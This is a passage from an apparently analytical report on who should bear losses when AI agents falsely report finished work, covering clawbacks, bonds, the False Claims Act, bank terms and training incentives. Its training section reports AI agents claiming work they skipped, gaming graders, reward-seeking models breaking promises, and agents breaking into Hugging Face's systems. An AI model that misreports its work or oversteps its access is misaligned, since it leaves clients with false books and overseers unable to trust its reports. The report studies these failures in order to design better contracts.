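| 14 days | 21% | 44% |
| 30 days | 39% | 59% |
| 90 days | 78% | 78% |
| 180 days | 95% | 90% |
| 365 days | 99.8% | 98% |

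In the first case, extending the period from 30 to 90 days doubles the share caught, while extending it from 180 to 365 days adds less than five percentage points. A short period seems to perform better in the second case, but it mostly catches the half that is easy to catch. A 30-day period catches only 24% of the slow half, which are probably the reports people have relied on longest.

The 60-day average is a guess, and both columns assume that somebody eventually discovers every false report. If a fifth are never discovered, the 78% falls to 62%. Discoveries may also come in batches. If false reports surface only at a yearly audit, a 90-day clause would help only with those from the three months before it.

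A clause could avoid some of this guesswork by counting the deadline from discovery, with an outer limit, as Visa's rule does for services never provided. The vendor would want the outer limit so it could eventually treat the fee as its own.

False reports remain profitable even with a long clawback period if the vendor only has to return the fee. After each false report, the vendor would keep an average of $121 of its $200 fee with a 30-day clawback and $45 with a 90-day clawback.

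### Evidence from executive pay

The best evidence on how people respond to clawback comes from company executives, whose bonuses often depend on reported profits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2015) proposed the rule that the agency adopted in 2022 as Rule 10D-1. If a listed company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any pay its current and former executives received because of the error. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026), this applies whether the cause was misconduct or a simple mistake.

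Suppose an executive earned a bonus of $1 million, but the corrected profit would have justified only $700,000. The company must recover the extra $300,000, even if the executive has already paid tax on it. According to Crowe's *Accounting restatement*, directors can let the executive keep the money only in limited circumstances. The clawback rule covers the three completed financial years before the company had to make the correction. It also bars the company from compensating executives for the money they return, so they can't pass the loss back to shareholders.

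A vendor's contract could copy most of this. The accounting firm would only have to show that the report was false, not that anyone at the vendor knew it was. The vendor would then have to repay the part of the fee that depended on the false count.

The rule has led to few recoveries so far. In 2025, 235 companies marked their annual reports as correcting earlier accounts, and 90 indicated that they had to analyse whether executives owed money. The National Law Review counts eight clawbacks that year, up from two in 2024, with four more companies undecided. Many of the errors probably didn't affect a figure used to set bonuses.

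Researchers have mostly studied companies that adopted clawback before it became compulsory. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) compared companies' records before and after adoption, with non-adopters as a control. After adoption, companies corrected their accounts less often, and their auditors charged less, finished sooner and reported fewer serious weaknesses in financial controls. Investors also reacted more strongly to the companies' reported profits, which suggests greater trust.

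A later study by the same researchers, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), found, however, that total manipulation did not fall after companies adopted clawbacks. Managers did less to inflate profit through accounting judgements, such as underestimating how many customers will fail to pay. They did more to inflate it by changing the business itself, such as cutting research to meet this year's target. Such changes harm the company but leave the accounts accurate, so they can't trigger a clawback. The shift was larger where managers were under strong pressure to meet short-term targets. Adopters' profitability and share prices looked better for up to three years, and then the gains reversed.

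Fewer corrections may also mean that companies admit fewer errors. *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?* (Pyzoha, 2015) reports an experiment in which financial executives were less willing to agree to a correction when more of their own pay was at stake, although a high-quality auditor reduced the effect. According to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*, the SEC's economists worried that managers might similarly label serious errors as minor to avoid clawbacks. They thought that covering minor corrections too would probably weaken the incentive to do this.

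These studies can't fully separate the effects of clawback from differences between the companies that volunteer for it and those that don't. Still, AI vendors could plausibly change their behaviour in a similar way. A vendor that loses its fee whenever a report overstates the number of invoices opened could have the agent open every invoice but read only one line of each. It could also make its reports vaguer, unless the contract required a full list of invoices, as the completion-report warranty does.

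The executive rule also has the advantage that listed companies have outside auditors, who can find errors that executives would prefer to leave alone. An AI contract may have no equivalent, so the accounting firm would need its own access to the transcript, or someone independent to check it.

### The bond argument

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to keep police and other officials from taking bribes when supervisors catch only some of those who do. One way is to pay officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they lose income if dismissed. To avoid overpaying them over a whole career, Becker and Stigler proposed that officials in effect post a bond when they start. They receive the income on it while they serve honestly and get it back at retirement, but forfeit it if caught cheating.

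An AI vendor could likewise deposit money with a third party and forfeit it after a proven false report. If p is the chance that the buyer proves the falsehood in time, and the vendor also has to return whatever it gained, cheating stops paying when

bond ≥ gain × (1 − p) / p

If the vendor's gain from a false report is the $200 fee, a bond of about $57 is enough to make cheating unprofitable with a 90-day period and a 78% chance of discovery. With a 30-day period, the bond has to be $308, because the vendor would get away with more false reports. Both amounts are far smaller than the $43,000 deposit needed to cover the firm's whole loss.

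But this treats each false report as a choice, when vendors usually choose only how much to spend on preventing them. The counting program from the insurance example costs $10 a month per customer and halves the 0.5% monthly chance of a costly false report. If 78% of such reports come to light in time, the program pays for itself only if each proven case costs the vendor at least about $5,150. The refund accounts for $200 of that, so the bond has to supply about $4,950.

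Locking up that sum for 90 days after every job would cost about $122 at 10% a year, too much for a $200 service. A bond shared across customers would be much cheaper. With 1,000 customers, the vendor could expect about twelve proven cases in 90 days at the higher rate. A shared bond of $100,000 would nearly always cover them, though one bad model update could cause enough cases to exhaust it. The bond would cost each customer 83 cents a month, plus a share of any forfeits.

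Bonds also give buyers a reason to find fault. A buyer who receives $4,950 for a reporting error has a reason to look for trivial ones, just as an employer who keeps a dismissed worker's bond has a reason to invent misconduct. An independent evaluator would help, as would paying the buyer only its actual loss and sending the rest of the bond elsewhere. Courts might also refuse to enforce a forfeiture that was out of proportion to the harm, since both US and English law restrict contractual penalties.

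### The False Claims Act

The US government can impose penalties that a private buyer can't. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 against suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment now owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim under the 2025 adjustment. Triple damages make up for the false claims the government misses as long as it catches at least one in three.

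Suppose a federal agency had bought the bookkeeping agent and paid $200 relying on the false report. If the agency proved that the vendor knew the report was false and that the whole fee was wasted, the vendor would owe at least $14,908, about 75 times its fee, and most of that would be the penalty. Courts usually base damages on what the government paid for and didn't get, so the $40,000 of duplicate payments would probably not count toward them.

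Knowledge under the False Claims Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Avoiding tests of the agent could count as knowledge, so it is riskier here than in an ordinary fraud claim. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on what a reasonable person could have believed. An honest vendor surprised by one false report would therefore not be liable.

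A vendor that billed in good faith could still become liable later, because the Act also covers companies that knowingly keep money they owe the government, including overpayments. If the vendor discovered on day 60 that its agent had skipped 300 invoices and quietly kept the fee, it could face a claim. The Act also applies to anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim, so a vendor or developer with no government contract could be liable too.

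The falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A vendor could defend itself by showing that the agency kept paying after learning that the agent's counts were unreliable.

Under the False Claims Act, the government generally has six years to sue, and in some cases up to ten. Private whistleblowers can sue on its behalf and receive 15–30% of what it recovers. They filed 979 such suits in the 2024 financial year. The whistleblower provision may be the Act's most useful feature for false completion, because a vendor's engineers can see how often its agents misreport their work, while buyers rarely see the transcripts.

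### Banks and payments made by agents

Some agents also spend their users' money, and users may ask a bank to reverse a payment that goes wrong. In late 2026, several large US banks told customers not to expect such reversals. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported in October that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were restricting outside agents. Bank of America said its limits would last while it worked out who was liable for payments that agents authorise.

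Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that JPMorgan changed its terms on October 27 to make customers who let an outside AI into their accounts bear all the losses, including those from actions they didn't intend. In November, Citi made customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their credentials or is hacked. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens emailed a similar warning. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, adds that the banks say they won't reverse transactions made by automated assistants, even mistaken ones. Citi exempts its own agents from the added liability.

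Wells Fargo's terms, which also apply to business banking, took effect on November 24. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The customer is liable even when an agent exceeds its instructions, until the bank learns that the customer has withdrawn the agent's access. According to Colliander, the customer must also keep proof of the withdrawal. Wells Fargo says customers can grant and withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't always see the change.

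The banks have a problem with evidence, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. They also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since agents could easily move deposits that now earn nothing to accounts that pay interest. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would pay $47 billion more a year if they had to offer 3% on those deposits.

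US law limits the effect of these terms on consumers. Regulation E caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, usually at $50 for a lost or stolen bank card reported within two business days. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by a person the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Colliander reports that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts.

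Credit cards fall under different rules, but their contracts can contain similar terms. A Citibank card agreement requires a customer to pay for purchases by anyone the customer lets use the account, even if the customer did not intend to be responsible for them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

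These terms mostly settle who authorised a payment. In a dispute over false completion, the buyer usually admits that it authorised the payment and complains that the vendor didn't do the work. A chargeback for a service the vendor never provided doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent paid, so the new terms shouldn't prevent it. Bank transfers have no general equivalent of chargeback. If the client in the invoice example let its own agent use the false books to pay suppliers by transfer, the bank would treat every duplicate payment as authorised, and the client would have to recover the $40,000 from someone else.

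The banks' terms may change. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents treat customers unfairly.

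## Which allocation rewards developers for honest completion reports

Refunds, warranties and penalties move money between companies, but how an agent reports its work depends largely on how its developer trained the model. Contract terms can make completion reports more honest only if they give someone a reason to change that training or check its results. That incentive depends on whether companies make more money from an honest report of a failed task or a false one, and on which company receives the difference.

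### How training produces false completion

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader can be a person, another language model or a program that runs tests. A grader that relies on the agent's final message rewards the report rather than the work, as Yang and colleagues put it, so a convincing false report scores as well as finished work.

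The problem is worst on long or tedious tasks. An agent can claim in one sentence to have opened the last 300 invoices, when opening them would take many steps. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a report admitting a gap may even score lower than one claiming full coverage, in which case training would discourage honesty. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, attributing them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

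*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also blames the grading of hard-to-check work. Its author found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the trickier parts of large projects and claimed to have finished. When asked whether they had completed the full instructions, the models typically answered at once that they had not. These are one researcher's impressions of older models on unusually hard tasks, but if the pattern holds more widely, a vendor could prevent some false reports by having its software ask that question before every delivery.

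Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve fooling the grader. If every training task is easy enough that the agent always does what it reports, training rewards an agent that has learned to finish the work and one that has learned to say it is finished equally. The two behave differently only when a customer assigns a longer job. In that case, a stricter grader would help only if the developer also added harder tasks.

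Some models respond strongly to what they believe the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared an early and a late training version of a model from the o3 line. The researchers led some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and led other copies to believe the reverse. The early version behaved much the same either way. The late version broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Grading honesty can therefore change behaviour, but the researchers warn that such a model may be honest only because it thinks its honesty is being graded.

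A developer that ignores honesty in training may get an honest model or a dishonest one largely by chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They also restarted training ten times from one saved halfway point, changing only the random sampling, and the admission rates ended between 11% and 88%. A developer that tracked only task success would not have noticed these differences.

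### What a developer can reward instead

The most direct remedy is to grade the report against the transcript. For a claim such as "I opened all 1,200 invoices", a program can count the files opened and give a false claim no credit. A model or a person has to judge claims about quality, which costs more and lets some false claims through. The agent may then learn to make the kinds of false claims the judge misses. Yang and colleagues mention an assistant that learned to call its own answers helpful or perfect, and did so until its developers wrote a rule against judging its own performance.

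Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to explain why penalties alone may not deter cheating. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task can't be solved. A monitor withholds the reward whenever it detects cheating. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so the agent still gains from concealed cheating unless the monitor catches nearly all of it. If cheating and concealing it together reduce the agent's gain by 5% of the reward, the monitor has to catch more than 95% of concealed cheating. A fine on top of the lost reward can help, but in one example it has to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

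Two other measures work better in this model. One is to remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, as the invoice count does for one kind of claim. The other is to reward honest reports of failure and check some of them. Suppose the agent gets half the normal reward for reporting that a task is impossible, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the task is possible. If nobody checks, the agent gets 0.5 for giving up. If the developer checks every report and gives no reward for false ones, the agent gets only 0.05 on average for giving up, so it does better by attempting the work.

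Hochberg reports that OpenAI began expanding its graders to judge how an agent completed a task, as well as whether it did, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The new graders also reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its separate misalignment monitors flag an attempt, because a penalty might teach the model to hide the behaviour.

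Rewarding bad news too heavily causes a different problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge whether a computer program was correct. A model earned a fixed reward for answering "correct", with no check, but earned a reward for answering "buggy" only if it also supplied an input that made the program fail. A model could therefore call a buggy program correct without risking its reward.

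The researchers predicted that the models would stay honest if the reward for a proven bug, multiplied by the chance that the proof worked, exceeded the reward for bluffing by saying "correct". The models' proofs worked about 70% of the time at the start, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.4 times the reward for bluffing. No run above that threshold ended in habitual bluffing. But when the expected reward for a proven bug was three times the reward for bluffing, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. When it was twice the reward for bluffing, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. A developer therefore has some room for error in setting the reward for admitting failure, but shouldn't make it as large as possible.

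OpenAI has also tested a separate reward for honesty. After answering, the model writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions, and another grader scores only the confession's honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward for its answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest admission is usually easier to write and verify than a convincing lie. Even if a lie fools the grader half the time, honesty earns more as long as the grader recognises a true admission more often than that.

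In one experiment, a weak grader counted words badly. The model learned to label its sentences with false word counts, and the grader became worse at noticing wrong answers. Over the same training, the model's confessions about those answers became almost 100% accurate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, that model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of about 4.4% of cases across its tests.

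Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and that models confess less reliably when they are genuinely confused. The completion report can also remain false even when the confession is true. The accounting firm would benefit only if the vendor shared the confession, and a vendor that earns its fee from apparent success has a reason to withhold it.

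It is also unclear how well such training works in commercial agents. OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward honest admissions of failure. Yet in the file-review tests, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues had no version without that training to compare, so the rate might otherwise have been even higher. But if OpenAI still used the remedy, it did not carry over well to long file reviews.

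Honesty training can also make a model less capable. Feng and colleagues made admissions much more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. This lowered task success in their smallest models and slightly raised it in a larger one. A developer competing on benchmark scores might not accept even a small drop in task success unless customers or contracts rewarded honesty.

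### What a failed task pays

Suppose an agent has failed a task, and its vendor earns h if the agent says so. The payoff from a false report depends on six amounts:

- F is the fee for a finished job.
- d is the chance that the buyer discovers the falsehood before paying.
- r is the chance that the buyer proves it after paying, if it did not discover it before.
- R is the refund the vendor then owes.
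- W is the damages the vendor owes on top of the refund.
- K is the penalty if the buyer discovers the falsehood before paying.

On average, a false report earns

(1 − d)[F − r(R + W)] − dK

and honesty pays if h is larger. The table uses a fee of $200, a 30% chance of discovery before payment, a 50% chance of proof afterwards and no early penalty. The last column shows how much more the vendor earns by finishing the job than by reporting a failure in whichever way pays best.

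| Terms | Honest report of failure | False report of success | Extra earned by finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, no refunds | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Payment by result | $0 | $140 | $60 |
| Payment by result, with fee clawback | $0 | $70 | $130 |
| The same, plus $80 for an admitted failure | $80 | $70 | $120 |
| Payment by result, with a warranty paying $2,400 in all | $0 | −$700 | $200 |

Payment by result gives the vendor the strongest reason to lie, because an honest failure earns nothing while 70% of false reports earn the full fee. It also rewards real work less than it seems to, because finishing the job earns only $60 more than falsely reporting it finished.

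Fee clawback halves the profit from lying but can't eliminate it. Even if the buyer eventually proved every false report, the vendor would only end up with zero, the same as if it had admitted failure. The buyer can close the gap by paying $80 for an admitted failure. In return, the accounting firm would learn which invoices it still had to check. The payment would reduce the vendor's effort only slightly, since finishing the job would still earn $120 more than admitting failure.

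The warranty makes lying very unprofitable without paying anything for failure. At these rates of discovery, any total payout above $400 would make lying unprofitable. The $2,400 in the table equals the liability cap for a year-long customer under many vendors' standard terms, but vendors rarely promise in those terms that a report is true.

Under a flat fee, the vendor earns $200 for the month whether its reports are honest or false, so only renewals can reward honesty. A buyer always notices an honest report of failure but discovers only 65% of false completion reports. If 20% of customers leave after an honest report of failure, at least 31% of those who discover a false report must leave for honesty to earn the vendor more.

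Users seem to get annoyed when they discover false reports. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of users' messages about disputed reports, compared with 18% in other sessions. Large customers can also apply public pressure. According to Fortune (2026), a director in AMD's AI group audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. A small accounting firm doesn't have that many sessions to study or a large audience for its complaints.

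### Where the incentives fail

The table shows what the vendor earns, but a separate developer may have trained the model. If that developer charges the vendor $50 per job, it receives the $50 whether the report is honest or false, so it is in the flat-fee position even if the vendor has given a generous warranty. An honest report might earn the developer slightly more, because the vendor would pay for the agent to open the remaining 300 invoices.

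The vendor can still respond by adding checks or switching to a more honest model, and models differ enough in honesty to give it a real choice. If enough vendors switched, developers would have a reason to compete on honesty. But a vendor can choose a model for its honesty only if it knows which models misreport least in its own line of work, and there are almost no published figures for bookkeeping.

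A contract could also pass some of the loss to the model's developer. In the table, 35% of false reports lead to a $2,400 payout, so each false report costs the vendor $840 on average. If the developer had to reimburse a tenth of that, it would owe $84 per false report. A developer whose model handled a million such jobs a month, with false reports in 0.5% of them, would then owe $420,000 a month. That could pay for a good deal of training, and one fix to the model would cover all the developer's customers.

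Liability has less effect on a company that can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people and companies have too little reason to take care when their assets can't cover the harm they might cause. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because it would partly cover losses they would never have paid themselves.

The warranty in the table stops deterring false reports when they are so common that the vendor can't pay every claim in full. Suppose a bad model update leads 500 customers to prove claims of $2,400 each, and the vendor has $100,000. Each customer gets $200, no more than a fee refund, and a false report is profitable again at $70. Insurance or a bond would restore the incentive to report honestly only if the vendor's premium or deposit depended on its record.

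Vendors can also lower the chance of proof by having agents make vaguer claims. "I reviewed the invoices" is harder to disprove than "I opened all 1,200". If the vaguer wording cut the chance of proof from 50% to 5%, a false report under the $2,400 warranty would earn $56 instead of losing $700. The completion-report warranty would prevent this by requiring a list of invoices, if the buyer treats a job without the list as incomplete.

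High damages can make agents too cautious. An agent is often unsure whether it has finished, for example because it can't tell if a folder contained every invoice. With the $2,400 warranty, claiming success pays only if the agent is at least 78% sure. With a $20,000 payout, that threshold would rise to 97%. The firm would then receive more reports of possible failure about work that was complete, and have to check them all. These reports would be a rational response to a badly chosen reward, as they were for the models that called correct programs buggy.

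An agent can also report accurately while leaving most of the work undone. If the vendor charges a flat fee and warrants only the report, it would still earn its $200 when its agent opened 100 invoices and admitted skipping 1,100. The contract has to reward the bookkeeping as well as the report, which is difficult because the quality of bookkeeping is harder to measure than the number of files opened.

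Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows that when a worker has several duties and an employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured duties draw effort away from the others. Weak rewards or a fixed wage can then work better. For bookkeeping, a buyer might do best to pay a moderate fee for matched or properly flagged invoices, firmly penalize false statements about which invoices the agent opened, and occasionally check the matches.

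### Liability in an experiment with expert sellers

People have faced similar incentives in the laboratory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied services such as car repair, where only the seller knows what the customer needs. They divided 936 students into groups of four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds.

Each customer was equally likely to need a minor or a major repair and did not know which. The seller posted a price for each repair. If the customer agreed to trade, the seller learned which repair the customer needed, then chose which repair to provide and which price to charge. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and a major one 6. A repair that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the customer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing.

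The researchers then varied the rules. Under liability, the seller had to provide a repair that solved the problem. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the repair it actually provided. The table shows results without competition or lasting reputations.

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
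| Insufficient repair when a major one was needed | 53% | Ruled out | 60% | Ruled out |
| Charged for a major repair after providing a minor one | 88% | 75% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

With liability, customers traded far more often and earned an average of 2.12 points a round, compared with 1.00 without it, even though they paid higher prices. They would have earned 1.6 by staying out, so without liability the average customer lost by taking part. Verifiability alone had almost no effect, although under standard theory it should have worked as well as liability. Sellers mostly set prices that made the cheaper repair more profitable, and then often provided it to customers who needed the major one.

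Charging for a major repair after doing a minor one resembles a false completion report that causes no loss. A mechanic who bills for a new filter without fitting one has lied even if the car runs well. Liability reduced this kind of overcharging only from 88% to 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Similarly, a vendor that pays only when a client loses money has little reason to correct a false count if the skipped invoices contained no duplicates. This supports a warranty that pays something for a false report whether or not it causes a loss.

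Reputation did not improve the work. When customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds but had no other protection, trade rose from 45% to 63%, but the rate of insufficient repairs stayed about the same, at 56%. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not reduce insufficient repairs either. A vendor's hope of renewals may therefore be a weak safeguard when buyers can't easily tell good work from bad. However, customers knew only their own history with a seller, and public ratings might have had more effect.

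The experiment makes a liability clause look more effective than it would be in practice, because its software prevented sellers from providing an insufficient repair. Nobody had to discover the fault, prove it or collect from an insolvent seller. Dulleck and colleagues also warn that strict liability is difficult to impose when a court can't verify the result or when the result depends partly on the customer's behaviour.

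*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulation that used language models in place of people. Every simulated customer chose to trade under liability, but the simulated experts still overcharged them unless the researchers had given the experts a dislike of unequal outcomes. The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment with people because the models' behaviour depended on the preferences the researchers assigned.

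### Evidence that contracts have changed training

The case that contract terms affect training is so far indirect. None of the studies discussed above compares a developer's models before and after its liability changed, or developers that offer warranties with those that don't. The known changes to training followed other events. OpenAI added impossible tasks to training in response to o3's false claims, and expanded its graders after the Hugging Face break-in. Either change may also have had a commercial motive, but neither shows that a refund or a damages claim would have the same effect.

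A before-and-after comparison would also need great care, because admission rates varied widely between identical training runs in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. If a developer accepted more liability and its next model admitted more failures, chance could explain the improvement. Commercial developers train far larger models and test them more before release, so their results may vary less. Outsiders would still want figures for several models over several years.

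According to Redwood Research's essay, commercial pressure will probably fix the faults that customers can easily notice and measure, but it probably won't be enough to fix the rest. False completion reports include both kinds. Contracts could help most with false reports that customers discover late, because a warranty or clawback can still cost the vendor money after the customer has paid.

### Who should bear the loss

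In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. When an AI agent falsely reports that its work is complete, who that is depends on whether the aim is to prevent the false report, detect it or absorb the loss.

| Party | Preventing false reports | Detecting them | Absorbing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can change the training behind many products at once | Can test the model but may not see the customer's job | Usually the most able |
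| Vendor | Can add a program that counts opened invoices | Usually holds the transcript | Can spread it over many customers, unless many claim at once |
| Deployer | Can choose the agent and its tasks | Can check a sample if it has the transcript | Often needs insurance |
| User | Can do very little | Can look for duplicate payments | Often the least able |

Few people argue openly that the user should pay, but the US banks' new terms for agents have that effect. The banks' reasons may hold for payments, but they do not apply to a client who relied on its accountant's books without knowing that an agent had prepared them. However, ignoring an obvious duplicate payment would justify reducing the client's claim.

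In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) sorts policies for AI agents into ordinary liability, immunity in return for safeguards such as audits and disclosure, and compensation funds that pay without finding fault. Haykel does not choose one, but calls for research on combining them.

Immunity would leave the user or the deployer with the loss, so it would be a fair exchange only if the audits reduced false reports. A compensation fund would pay the client faster than a lawsuit, but if every developer contributed at the same rate, honest developers would subsidise dishonest ones. The fund could avoid this by charging developers more when their models had higher rates of false completion reports, as long as someone measured those rates independently.

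Vendors' standard terms place most of the loss on the deployer, and Schneier's argument about replacing staff with software also supports making the deployer answer to its customers. This allocation protects the client and gives the accounting firm a reason to spend $20 checking ten invoices. It gives the developer a reason to train agents to report honestly only if firms can tell which agents do so and are willing to pay more for them.

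*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this trade-off theoretically. An expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, decides whether to use an AI system and whether to spend resources checking its advice. The company that makes the system decides how much to invest in accuracy, and the expert can't observe that investment. A client suffers if the expert acts on a false answer.

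An expert who is liable makes the right decisions about using and checking the AI, but the developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy. Making the developer liable leads it to invest, but the expert checks less. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability is better only when it leads to checking and the checking is critical. As the technology becomes more accurate, checking matters less and the case for developer liability strengthens.

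Less intuitively, they also find that making the developer liable can discourage experts from using AI at all, because the experts expect to check it less and fear for their reputations if something goes wrong. Experts who are better at catching errors can also lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. The accounting firm's checks might similarly let its supplier tolerate more false reports, unless the supplier faced a penalty for each one the firm caught, which is the purpose of the early penalty K in the payoff model.

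De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable unless the expert failed to check. This rule further narrows the case for placing the loss on the expert, mostly to situations where experts care little about their reputations. A court would have to establish whether the expert checked, which may be difficult for a doctor's judgement but is fairly easy for invoices. The firm could record which ten invoices it chose and what it found in the transcript.

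Their theory depends on the deployer being unable to observe the developer's investment. They cite Hay and Spier (2005), who studied products that injure third parties and found that making users solely liable can work well if those users can pay and can see how much the manufacturer spends on safety. Those users correspond to this report's deployers. Independent figures comparing how often models falsely report completion would therefore strengthen the case for deployer liability, because firms could choose honest models and pay more for them. If users can't pay in full, Hay and Spier found that it may be desirable to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. An insolvent accounting firm would be a deployer in that position.

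Others would place more of the loss on vendors. Clifford Chance and Mayer Brown both link responsibility to control, which would make the vendor responsible for the false report in the invoice example. The firm in that example had more control over how much harm followed, because it decided to pass the books on without checking them.

I think the vendor should pay first for a false report, up to an amount that insurance or a bond can cover, as long as the deployer made an agreed check and reported any problem promptly. The deployer should bear the rest, which gives it a reason to limit how much depends on one unchecked report. The vendor should also recover a share from the developer, since otherwise the company that trains the model may lose nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell some of their agents directly, and for those agents a single warranty would be enough to make the developer pay for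 false reports.
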